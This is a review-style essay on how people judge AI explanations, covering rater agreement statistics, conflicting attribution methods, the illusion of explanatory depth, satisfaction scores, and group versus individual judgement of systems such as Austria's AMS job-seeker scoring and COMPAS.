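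Auditors are nearly absent here too. Only one of the 82 studies concerned auditing. In it, health experts inspected a model and could remove risk functions they considered faulty. Only three studies examined how people with a particular health condition responded to explanations. The review therefore provides much more evidence about clinicians than about the patients their decisions affect.

The evidence on developers comes mainly from interviews. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language systems, most of them in industry. The interviewees thought a useful explanation should reflect what the model actually does and be easy to understand, and some wanted help finding faults. Eleven said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. The interviewees also described explanations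 that made sense to them but not to their clients. So developers and clients may both want an understandable explanation but disagree about whether a particular explanation is understandable.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier workshop that ran into this difficulty. Mixed groups drawn from 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers were asked to agree on what explainability is. They produced several definitions. In one, explainability gives people a summary they can use to check that a model serves its purpose. In another, it helps people and models make better decisions together. All the groups included the context and the people concerned, but Bhatt and colleagues concluded that it was unclear how those people should agree on the properties of a good explanation, or test for them.

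### Agreement and chance

Even people who share a criterion can disagree about whether a particular explanation meets it. Measuring that disagreement is harder than counting matching verdicts.

Suppose two raters read the same 100 refusal letters. Each calls 80 of them sufficient, and they give the same verdict on 70. This looks like reasonable agreement, but two people who each approved 80 letters at random would do almost as well. They would both approve about 64 letters (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

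κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value is low here because the raters mostly reject different letters. Both approve 65 letters and both reject 5, but each rejects another 15 that the other approves. A lender would learn very little from these ratings about which letters to rewrite, because the second rater approves three quarters of the letters that the first rejects.

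If each rater had approved only 50 letters and they had again agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.4. The same raw agreement can therefore give very different kappas, depending on how often the raters approve. Studies with more than two raters often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement and has the same zero and maximum.

### Three readers, one explanation

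Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, had crowd workers rate explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model. The model received questions with their correct answers and had to explain the answers. One item described a man in an oven mitt who is about to cook some meat, and the answer to explain was that he is cooking something to eat. GPT-3 wrote that cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat. This is true and relevant but adds almost nothing, so reasonable people might disagree about whether it is acceptable.

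Three workers judged each explanation. Alpha for acceptability was 0.34 on commonsense questions and 0.39 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If workers had approved half of all explanations, an alpha of 0.34 would mean two workers agreed on about 67% of them, compared with 50% by chance. All three workers accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's default explanations for the commonsense questions and 31.5% for the others.

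People can agree more than this on other tasks. Four members of Donoso-Guzmán's team chose which papers to include in their review, and they discussed their disagreements until a version of kappa for several raters rose above 0.8. Selecting papers using a written list of conditions is probably easier than judging explanations, and the team could also discuss what the conditions meant.

The workers may have applied different criteria when judging whether an explanation was "acceptable". Wiegreffe and colleagues also collected ratings of narrower qualities and correlated them with acceptability. Grammar had the strongest correlation (0.31), followed by generality (0.25), support for the answer (0.22) and factual accuracy (0.17). New information had almost none (0.05). These correlations are all weak, so no single quality explains much of the acceptability ratings.

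People agree more about whether an explanation is grammatical than about whether it supports the answer. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain* (2022) reports agreement on grammar, measured by alpha, of 0.63 for easy questions and 0.61 for hard ones. For whether the explanation supported the answer, alpha was 0.51 for easy questions and 0.43 for hard ones. Agreement was therefore lowest on whether explanations supported the answers to hard questions, where a reader is most likely to need an explanation.

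These models are old, and current ones write far better. Better explanations should remove many disagreements about wording, but alpha need not rise. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter to choose the best of five GPT-3 explanations, and compared its choices with a set of poor explanations written by people. Before filtering, 78.9% of preferences went to GPT-3 and alpha was 0.5. After filtering, 93.5% went to GPT-3, yet alpha fell to 0.25. If the preferences are treated as simple categories, these figures imply that pairs of workers agreed about 82% of the time before filtering and 91% after. Alpha still fell because the preferences had become so one-sided that chance would have produced most of the agreement.

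Alpha after filtering was only 0.05 against a better set of human explanations. The same calculation gives about 56% agreement, so in this case the workers really were divided. Readers who see a low alpha for a modern system therefore also need the raw agreement to tell whether the panel was divided or nearly unanimous.

The study's design probably helped the workers agree. In pilot tests, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to avoid bias against explanations when they disagreed with the system's answer, so they had GPT-3 explain only correct answers. A loan officer, by contrast, may have to judge the explanation for a refusal he thinks is wrong. He may then reject an accurate explanation that a colleague who agrees with the refusal would accept.

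### Methods that contradict each other

Developers can also face conflicting explanations of a single output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance who used feature attribution. 22 of them almost always applied more than one method to the same output, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against.

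The interviewees paid little attention to the exact numbers, since 24 of them considered the values from different methods incomparable. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits.

The refused applicant's two sets of attributions can illustrate all six measures. With the average applicant as the baseline, her attributions were 0 for income, −4.5 for missed payments and −2 for years at her address. With a baseline of zero, they were 8, −6 and 1. The first four measures below use the two attributions in each set that are largest in absolute value, and the last two use all three inputs.

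| Measure | What it compares | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
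| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 1/3 |

The two explanations conflict badly by these measures, although both are correct and differ only in their baseline. A loan officer who wants to know how an applicant differs from the usual one should use the first, so stating the purpose settles this disagreement.

When explanations of a complex model disagree, specifying their purpose may not resolve the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words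 in the same position. Some pairs agreed well, including two popular methods that scored regions of photographs. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may give explanations that are false in different ways. If so, no choice of purpose would make them all correct.

They then showed conflicting pairs to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Even so, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it. A panel voting this way would produce a clear majority for KernelSHAP, but if members chose it because they knew the name, that majority would add no information about the model, however large it was.

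*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to address the conflict during training. Developers would reward a model for producing outputs on which the explanation methods agree, and could control how strongly to do so. This might help if the model became simpler around each case and therefore easier to explain correctly. But agreement between methods does not establish that this has happened, because two methods can make the same mistake. When Dhaini and colleagues held their interviews in 2023 and 2024, some interviewees still found it difficult to compare explanations from different methods because they had no benchmark.

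### A verdict for each role

One reply is that different criteria do no harm as long as each role gets its own explanation. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, develop this position from theory and interviews with six nurses and six AI experts. In their example, a system recommends a change in a patient's medication and explains it with scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. Someone validating the system can see from these scores how it reached the recommendation, while a practitioner wants to know why the new dose makes clinical sense. If practitioners find the scores useless, that is no reason to take them away from the validator.

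Liao and colleagues suggest that a developer could score an explanation method on all twelve criteria and weight the scores by the importance ratings for each purpose. The same method might then score well for making decisions and badly for auditing.

However, a weighted average lets good scores on some criteria make up for failure on another. If the end users' ratings for making a decision were used directly as weights, faithfulness would make up about 9% of the total, so an explanation that scored zero for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would get about 91%. The false letter about two years at one address could pass easily, even though the people who supplied the weights put faithfulness among their top criteria. A minimum score for faithfulness would prevent this.

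The medication example has a similar difficulty. A practitioner might read that the dose should be lowered because the patient's kidneys are weak. That could be sound medical advice even if the system had mainly used the patient's age. She could judge whether the reason made clinical sense, but she would need a validator with access to the system to tell her whether the system had used it. Her verdict would then depend on the validator's, so the two roles would not be separate. Meske and colleagues recognise that such explanations raise the question of how to keep them faithful.

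Dividing people by role doesn't remove the disagreements within each role. The crowd workers who rated GPT-3 disagreed even though they all had the same task, and so did the people who chose between conflicting attributions. Participants in Bhatt's workshop discussed a tool that screens applications for rented flats. They thought applicants who already know how the system works could use an explanation to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being refused. A lender that set one criterion for all applicants would likewise have to decide whose success counted.

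Separate verdicts are adequate when each person uses their own explanation and no decision depends on combining the verdicts. A developer, for example, can use attributions that no customer sees to look for faults. But the verdicts have to be combined when a lender decides whether to buy a scoring system or a regulator decides whether to allow it. An applicant and a loan officer who argue about a refusal also need explanations that do not contradict each other. Each may find their own explanation clear, but that does not help if her letter gives her short stay at her address as the reason and his screen gives her missed payments.

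In such cases, everyone could agree to require only that an explanation be true of the system, and leave its length, wording and completeness to the people who will use it. The survey suggests that experts and end users would both accept this requirement. However, the crowd workers could not check it, because they saw only the question, the answer and GPT-3's reasons.

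## Can people tell a good explanation from a bad one?

Most people who receive an explanation, like those crowd workers, can judge it only by whether they feel they understand. A collective verdict combines these individual judgements, so its value depends on how well people's feeling of understanding matches their actual understanding.

### Zips and bicycles

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand how things work better than they do. A later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the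 mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their own knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their understanding of mechanisms. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia usually knows that she doesn't. But people can be wrong about how things work even when they see them every day. Rebecca Lawson asked people to pick out the correct design of a bicycle, and some of the wrong designs had a chain running round both wheels, which would make steering impossible. According to NPR Illinois (2015), over a quarter of participants chose wrongly in one of her studies and 43% in another.

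People can also be equally confident about two subjects when they know more about one than the other. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of respondents said they could explain healthy nutrition, and over 70% said the same of climate change. At least 63% then identified the accepted definition and explanation of healthy nutrition, but only about 41% did so for climate change.

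Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of the illusion, and *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) applies them to AI explanations. First, people mistake a remembered picture of a thing for the ability to reconstruct it. Second, they mistake knowing the names of its parts for knowing how the parts work. For example, a loan applicant who can list income, missed payments and address may think she knows how the lender combines them. Third, people rarely practise explaining complicated things. Fourth, they have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, whereas someone asked to name a capital city knows when the task is finished. The fourth cause is the most troubling for a panel judging whether an explanation is sufficient, because people can hardly notice what is missing if they don't know what should be there.

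People may also answer an easier question than the one a researcher asks. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to pair a phone with it. A loan officer might likewise rate his understanding of a scoring system highly because he knows what to do with the score.

In the three preregistered studies of a recent paper, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zip works then rated their knowledge of how snow forms lower than they had before. Explaining a zip can't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow, so the drop may partly reflect a general loss of confidence. Researchers who want to know whether people misjudge an AI explanation therefore need to test people's understanding as well as asking them to rate it before and after.

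### Sixteen loan applications

Chromik and colleagues did both. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform, where a model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. Participants saw 16 applications in a table. Each cell's shading showed how much that fact raised or lowered the predicted risk, as measured by Shapley values. Participants could also load more applications, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

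In the main study, 107 online participants, all with university degrees, rated their understanding five times. Another 40 people took part over a video call with a moderator and skipped the first stage. A rating of 1 meant knowing which facts the model used, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the values interacted.

| Stage | Online average | Moderated average |
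|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| Explored the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Took a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online participants feel they understood more, but after seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before reading any explanation. The stage of the study accounted for about 21% of the variation in ratings, excluding stable differences between people.

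The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the model's prediction for a new borrower from five possible answers. In the other two, they chose which of three borrowers the model rated most or least risky. Random guessing would get about 1.9 right on average (6/5 + 2/3). Online participants averaged 2.66 and moderated participants 2.85, so both groups knew something about the model but not much.

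They also got about two thirds of the questions wrong without noticing, since their ratings did not fall until they compared their answers with the model's. Writing out an explanation, which exposed the illusion in the original studies, made a significant difference only in the moderated study, where people explored the explanations for an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes online. The final fall in ratings depended on how many answers a participant had got right, which suggests that people were responding to evidence about this model and had not just become more modest.

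Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations taught people. Participants may have done better than chance partly because they already knew that a bad credit history is a bad sign. This doesn't affect the result about ratings. A lender that had stopped after the second stage would have recorded a significant gain in understanding, with no indication of how people would score on the test.

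### What a satisfaction score measures

Many researchers only ask people to agree or disagree with statements, or to rate an experience, and then average the answers. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", and how mentally demanding it was to understand the AI's decisions.

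In 2018, Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, along with measures of trust and understanding. In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), Mertes, Huber and colleagues report using seven of the scale's eight items, which they describe as covering confidence, predictability, reliability, safety, wariness, performance and likeability. Most of these are qualities of a system or attitudes towards one, so participants may have been rating their trust in the AI as well as their satisfaction with its explanations.

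The main limitation is that the person filling in the form has nothing to compare the explanation with, and better wording would not change that. The applicant who received the false letter about two years at one address could sincerely agree that it was clear, detailed and useful, and she would have given the same answers if it had been true.

Mertes and colleagues found that people can also report similar satisfaction with explanations that differ in how much they help. They asked 131 people aged 18 to 29 to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture as an ankle boot or a sneaker. Participants judged eight pictures, half of which the classifier had mislabeled, so recognizing the shoe was not enough to predict the label. One group saw no explanations. Another saw counterfactual images, altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. A third saw "alterfactual" images,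 in which the shoe was altered as much as possible without changing the answer, to show what the classifier ignored. The fourth saw both kinds of image.

The table gives each group's advantage in prediction over the group without explanations, in standard deviations, and its average satisfaction.

| Explanation | Advantage in prediction | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | about 0.28 | 3.54 |
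| Alterfactual | 0.79 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.97 | 3.58 |

The first advantage, calculated from the other differences that Mertes and colleagues report, is too small to distinguish from chance with about 33 people per group. The other two are substantial. But satisfaction scores differed no more than chance would produce, so a developer choosing an explanation by its satisfaction score would have had no reason to avoid the counterfactuals.

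A high rating for ease may even be a sign that an explanation misleads people. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals, and tested separately how well people understood what an explanation stated and what they inferred about what it left out. People found an explanation easiest when they understood what it stated but drew wrong conclusions about what it left out. The zero beside the refused applicant's income is similarly easy to read but also easy to misinterpret.

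### Plates of food

Explanations can also be meant to help people make decisions, and Buçinca and colleagues tested whether ratings would identify the ones that do. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and they made its answers correct for 75% of the photographs. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised, and the other showed four plates it supposedly considered similar.

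Two online experiments tested two ways of explaining an AI's judgements about the fat content of food, showing similar plates and listing ingredients. In one, 183 participants knew each plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. In the other, participants saw the AI's recommendation and then judged the plate's fat content themselves. They trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they noticed more of the AI's errors when shown similar plates.

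In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone who sees four plates of fries beside a photograph of churros can notice the mistake without knowing anything about AI. With an ingredient list, a reader can notice a similar mistake only by checking each item against the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking hard when they can, so they may have found a tidy list pleasant to use because it made checking seem unnecessary.

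These results conflict less than they seem to with *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA. The review recommends prediction tasks, together with interviews, for studying what users believe about a system. Buçinca and colleagues object that a prediction task forces people to attend to the explanation, which they may not do when making a decision. But prediction tasks suit an auditor, who may need to predict how a system will treat future applicants, while decision tasks suit a loan officer, who needs to decide about a current one. Neither result supports using ratings in place of a test.

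### A bail model without the race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to mislead people, whereas the less helpful explanations discussed so far were honest attempts. They built a model that classified defendants as risky or not risky for bail, with separate rules for African American defendants and a rule that used gender. Their explanation of the model left out race and gender and included facts a legal expert would expect, such as previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's own rules.

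Lakkaraju and Bastani generated the explanation by searching for a short set of rules that would give the same outputs as the model as often as possible. They banned facts that users would object to and rewarded the search for including facts that users would want. Developers often judge this kind of explanation by its fidelity, the share of outputs that match. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because permitted facts can stand in for prohibited ones.

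Suppose a lender's system refuses everyone born abroad. In the lender's records, everyone born abroad has spent less than two years at their current address, and everyone else has spent longer. The explanation "it refuses people with less than two years at their address" then matches every past decision, even though the system doesn't use time at address. An immigrant who relied on this explanation and waited two years to reapply would be refused again.

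The experts judged the model by a sensible standard, that race does not belong in a bail decision. They rejected the model when they saw from its actual rules that it used race. No more than about one in ten can have trusted it then, since trust cannot exceed 100%. When the explanation hid the model's use of race, they applied the same standard to false evidence. Ten more experts reading the same explanation would probably have reached the same conclusion.

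### Fluent reasons

None of these experiments used explanations written by language models, and there are reasons to expect those to be harder to judge. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that readers feel a matter is clear, and are less likely to check it elsewhere, when a model arranges reasons and consequences in a neat chain, uses metaphors close to their own experience, and sounds confident. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that easy access to AI answers will strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may count information as their own knowledge if they can easily look it up. Neither paper tested how people read model-written explanations, but both arguments fit what is known about labels and mechanisms, since a fluent paragraph supplies many labels.

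Some designers want these qualities. Meske and colleagues, for example, recommend narrative explanations that, where appropriate, put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive algorithmic detail. This is a reasonable response to practitioners who cannot use a list of attributions. But if developers design an explanation to be plausible, practitioners' agreement that it makes sense shows only that the design worked. Developers still need evidence that the explanation is true, particularly because some researchers, such as Sarkar (2024), deny that a language model's account of its output reflects the process behind it.

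In *Trust in Transparency*, a small interview study, Sunny (2025) observed seven people using a loan system whose explanations included summaries written by a language model. The participants submitted invented applications and changed the details to see what happened. One of them, a data science student, found that the system accepted an income of 30,000 and refused 25,000, and complained that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did". With so few participants, all from the author's neighbourhood and extended circle of friends, the study cannot show how often people notice such mismatches. But it illustrates how noticing one may depend on being able to run the system again with a different income, which the student could do and the applicant with the false letter cannot.

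### When explanations help

The same experiments also give good evidence that explanations can help. People predicted the classifier's output better when they saw what it ignored, seeing similar plates of food helped people notice an AI's errors, and legal experts rejected a bail model when they saw its true rules. In each case, the explanation gave people information they could combine with what they already knew about shoes, food or the law.

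Telling readers which facts are irrelevant to a decision may be especially useful, because they otherwise fill in that gap themselves. Mertes and colleagues give the example of a refused loan. "If your income was higher, you would be creditworthy" leaves open whether skin colour also played a part, while "no matter what your skin color is, the decision would not change" rules it out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) generalises the idea with a method that first identifies what an explanation leaves unspecified, so that another explanation can cover it before readers draw their own conclusions.

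This approach has its own risks. To generate alterfactual images, Mertes and colleagues look for large changes that leave the output the same and keep the case equally far from the point where the output would change. In the original loan formula, if the applicant earned €55,000 and had missed three payments, her score would still be 3 (11 − 9 + 1), as far below 6 as before. Income and missed payments both affect the score, but these two changes cancel out. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that only irrelevant features have changed. If the lender presented this case as evidence that income and missed payments didn't matter, few applicants would spot the error.

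The amount and order of information matter too. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that people understand a system better when given a moderate level of detail, and that they can benefit from seeing a simple version before a more detailed one. Results on interactive explanations are mixed. Some users evidently need direction as well as the freedom to explore, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) proposes a conversational guide that corrects users when they read more into an explanation than it supports. It cites repeated findings that people turn an explanation of one output into a belief about the whole system, and that explanations that are easy to understand can still produce inaccurate interpretations. Chromik and colleagues studied this problem in 2021, and it persists.

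Requiring people to make a preliminary decision before they see the system's recommendation may also help. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment in which people performed best when they had to do this. A loan officer who has already decided to accept an applicant has a reason to question the system's explanation for refusing the loan, but an officer who sees the refusal first may only look for reasons to agree with it.

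Expertise is a less dependable safeguard. The 2024 survey reports that novices usually gain less from explanations than experts and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. But Chromik and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and missed problems in the data and the model. Working with models every day may make people more familiar with these charts without making them more skeptical.

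### Errors that people share

Pooling a panel's judgements can remove errors that go in different directions, but not errors that the members share, and the experiments contain both kinds.

The crowd workers who rated GPT-3's explanations often disagreed about which were acceptable, so their verdicts must have depended partly on the individual rater. Chromik and colleagues asked six participants to think aloud, and found that some overestimated how much the facts about a borrower interacted while others underestimated it. Averaging people's judgments could reduce errors like these. A majority vote would also have picked a working bicycle in Lawson's research, even in the study where 43% of people chose a wrong design.

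People tend to overrate their own understanding, so averaging their ratings does not remove the error. When online participants saw their test results, their average rating fell by a full point, and 72% of them ended with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations. If the errors had been random, overestimates and underestimates would have balanced out and the average would have stayed about the same. A larger group would therefore have produced a more precise estimate of the same inflated figure. In the food experiment, too, the group as a whole tended to prefer ingredient lists.

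People who read the same text with similar expectations are likely to make the same errors. Several people in Chromik's study assumed that more of something, such as dependants, must always push the risk in the same direction, and they called the model illogical when it did not. The legal experts shared the sound expectation that a fair bail model considers a person's record and ignores race, and Lakkaraju and Bastani used that expectation to mislead them. The evidence suggests that people share errors across several kinds of explanation, but it is indirect because it comes mostly from group averages and not from measurements of how closely one person's errors match another's.

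Which of the two kinds of error people make seems to depend on what they are judging. Judgments of whether a letter is clear or detailed enough vary from person to person, and a panel could reasonably average them. Averaging is unlikely to help people judge whether the letter is true, because readers who have only the letter all lack the same information. The applicant whose own refusal exposed the false letter knew it was false because of what had happened to him, not because he was a better judge of letters.

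## Does judging together improve the verdict?

So far, most people judging explanations have worked alone, and researchers have combined their answers afterwards. Members of a real panel would discuss the explanation together. They could divide up the reading and correct each other, and the applicant whose own refusal exposed the false letter could show that refusal to the others. They could also distract each other, or agree just to finish. Few experiments compare groups with individuals on explanations of the same AI system, so some of the evidence comes from groups that used AI advice or debated how much explanation the public needs.

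### Harald's chances of finding work

The most direct comparison concerns a system that Austria never put into use. Starting in 2015, a private company developed an algorithm for the public employment agency, the AMS, to predict each job-seeker's chances of finding work. It used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum, much like the loan formula, into a probability. The inputs included age, education, nationality and work history. Counsellors would have seen a short-term and a long-term score for each person and used them to choose what support to offer. They could have overruled a score only by giving a reason. Privacy objections halted the project in 2021.

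In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) explained this system to 43 people with no technical knowledge of AI. Twelve worked alone and 31 in eight groups of three to five. The explanation was a set of 36 printed sheets, each answering one question, such as who operates the system. There were nine sheets on each of four topics: the data, the calculation, how counsellors would use the scores, and the political and institutional background. Everyone read a mock newspaper article, received the four most basic sheets, and could ask for more detailed ones at any time.

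Participants then read the file of a fictional job-seeker, Harald G., and answered four questions: whether he could change the data stored about him, how the system rated his chances (high, medium or low), which of three kinds of support he would get, and whether he could appeal. Guessing would produce about 1.7 correct answers on average (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2).

People who worked alone got about 3.2 answers right on average, while members of groups got about 2.2. One group of five, mainly job trainers, raised the group average by answering everything correctly. The other seven groups averaged about 1.8, barely better than guessing.

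The answers to the question about Harald's chances show part of the reason. Several individuals calculated his exact score, but no group did. The members of one group, who all had university degrees, found the sheet with the weights but could not work out which figures to use, and instead estimated his chances by comparing him with another job-seeker. Schmude and colleagues think people working alone could concentrate better. Groups could split the sheets between them, but one participant complained that reading only a part was not enough. Individuals asked for at least as many sheets as whole groups did.

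The comparison is somewhat unfair to the groups. Individuals had 40 minutes for reading and answering, while groups had 30 because they spent another ten debating whether Austria should use the system. Eleven of the twelve individuals had a degree, compared with about half of the group members. Either difference could account for much of the gap. The study gives no sign that groups understand explanations better than individuals do, but it doesn't establish that they understand them less well.

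It also shows that the group members whose verdict matters most can give up. Two of the groups consisted of job-seekers, the people the system would have scored. Their eight members averaged 1.5 correct answers, and several stopped trying. "I don't know, I'm too stupid for that," one said. Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she could understand every word but not what they were about. In other groups, someone who got stuck could hand the problem to a colleague, but this rarely happened among the job-seekers. The political argument for agreement gives the most weight to assent from those who lose most by a decision, so a group verdict that these members went along with because they had given up would carry very little weight.

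Participants' ratings of their own understanding reflected almost none of this. Twenty of the 43 gave the same rating before and after seeing the explanations. One said her understanding was still "good", but better informed than the superficial understanding she had rated as good before. People apparently adjusted their idea of good understanding as they found out how much there was to know.

### Ten minutes to decide

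Each group then had ten minutes to decide whether the agency should deploy the system. All participants also voted privately at the start and end of the study.

| Group | Private votes for deployment, before | Group's decision | Private votes for deployment, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (retired volunteers) | 1 of 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| B (staff and volunteers of a civic organisation) | 3 of 4 | No | 0 of 4 |
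| C (job counsellors and a trainer) | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| D (former job-seekers) | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| E (job-seekers) | 0 of 3 | No | 1 of 3 |
| F (job-seekers) | 4 of 5 | No | 3 of 5 |
| G (training and executive staff) | 2 of 4 | No | 1 of 4 |
| H (mainly job trainers) | 0 of 5 | No | 0 of 5 |
| Alone | 4 of 12 | – | 2 of 12 |

Eleven of the 31 group members changed their vote, compared with two of the 12 people who worked alone. But the changes went both ways, so support among group members rose only from 10 to 11.

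Groups A and B both ended in unanimity, but their final votes do not show how differently they had examined the system. One member of group B supported the system until reading the weights, which favoured men over women and counted caring duties only for women. This member considered that decades out of date. Another called these strong arguments, and all three supporters changed their minds. Group A read mostly about the data and paid little attention to the weights. One member argued that even a flawed system was better than a counsellor who dislikes you, and another said that AI was coming anyway. A third then voted yes, but said this was for the sake of an overall solution and not because of a change of mind. The fourth voted yes while leaning towards no.

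Schmude and colleagues stop short of calling this groupthink, the habit of putting agreement ahead of scrutiny, because group A's members voiced their doubts openly. They suggest that the group needed someone whose job was to argue the other side. Consistent with this, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who took advice from panels of AI systems, reports that near-unanimous panels made people rely on the advice too much and that a single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform.

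Group F's result is stranger, because the group rejected the system although four of its five members had privately supported it beforehand and three still did afterwards. Its decision went against the majority's private view at both points. A lender that asked such a panel to approve its refusal letters would learn more from the members' private votes than from the group's decision.

Confidence was not a reliable guide either. Twenty participants became more confident in their vote and eight became less confident. Confidence fell most in two people who worked alone and had asked for more sheets than anyone else. One of them changed from yes to no, saying that too much information was still missing, especially about how hard it would be for counsellors to disagree with a score.

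### Following the machine together

There is no agreed correct answer to whether Austria should deploy a scoring system, so nobody can mark the votes right or wrong. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied predictions, which can be checked against what happened. They asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants saw eight facts and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. Another 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

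Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference no larger than chance would produce. However, they got there differently.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The resulting gains and losses nearly cancelled out because the program was right in only 56.7% of the cases. If it had been right 90% of the time and reliance had stayed the same, groups would have scored about 72% and individuals about 61%, making the groups' deference look like good collective judgement.

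The chat logs suggest why groups deferred to the program. Some groups opened with its prediction and spent their time discussing whether it was reasonable. Others used it to break a deadlock, and one member wrote "let's just go with the machine". The groups had to agree, and the program gave them an answer that belonged to none of the members. A panel could easily use an official explanation printed at the top of its papers in the same way.

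Chiang and colleagues also asked participants how strongly each of the eight facts influenced the program, and compared the answers with the facts' actual correlation with its predictions. On a scale where 1 means perfect correspondence, individuals averaged 0.05 and group members 0.10. The difference was not significant, and both scores indicate almost no understanding. Nobody had received an explanation, so the result is not evidence against explanations, but it shows that discussing the program's outputs taught people almost nothing about how it worked.

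Groups did better in two respects. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Six other measures of fairness showed no significant difference. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the program, perhaps because members who suspected a mistake were encouraged by the others.

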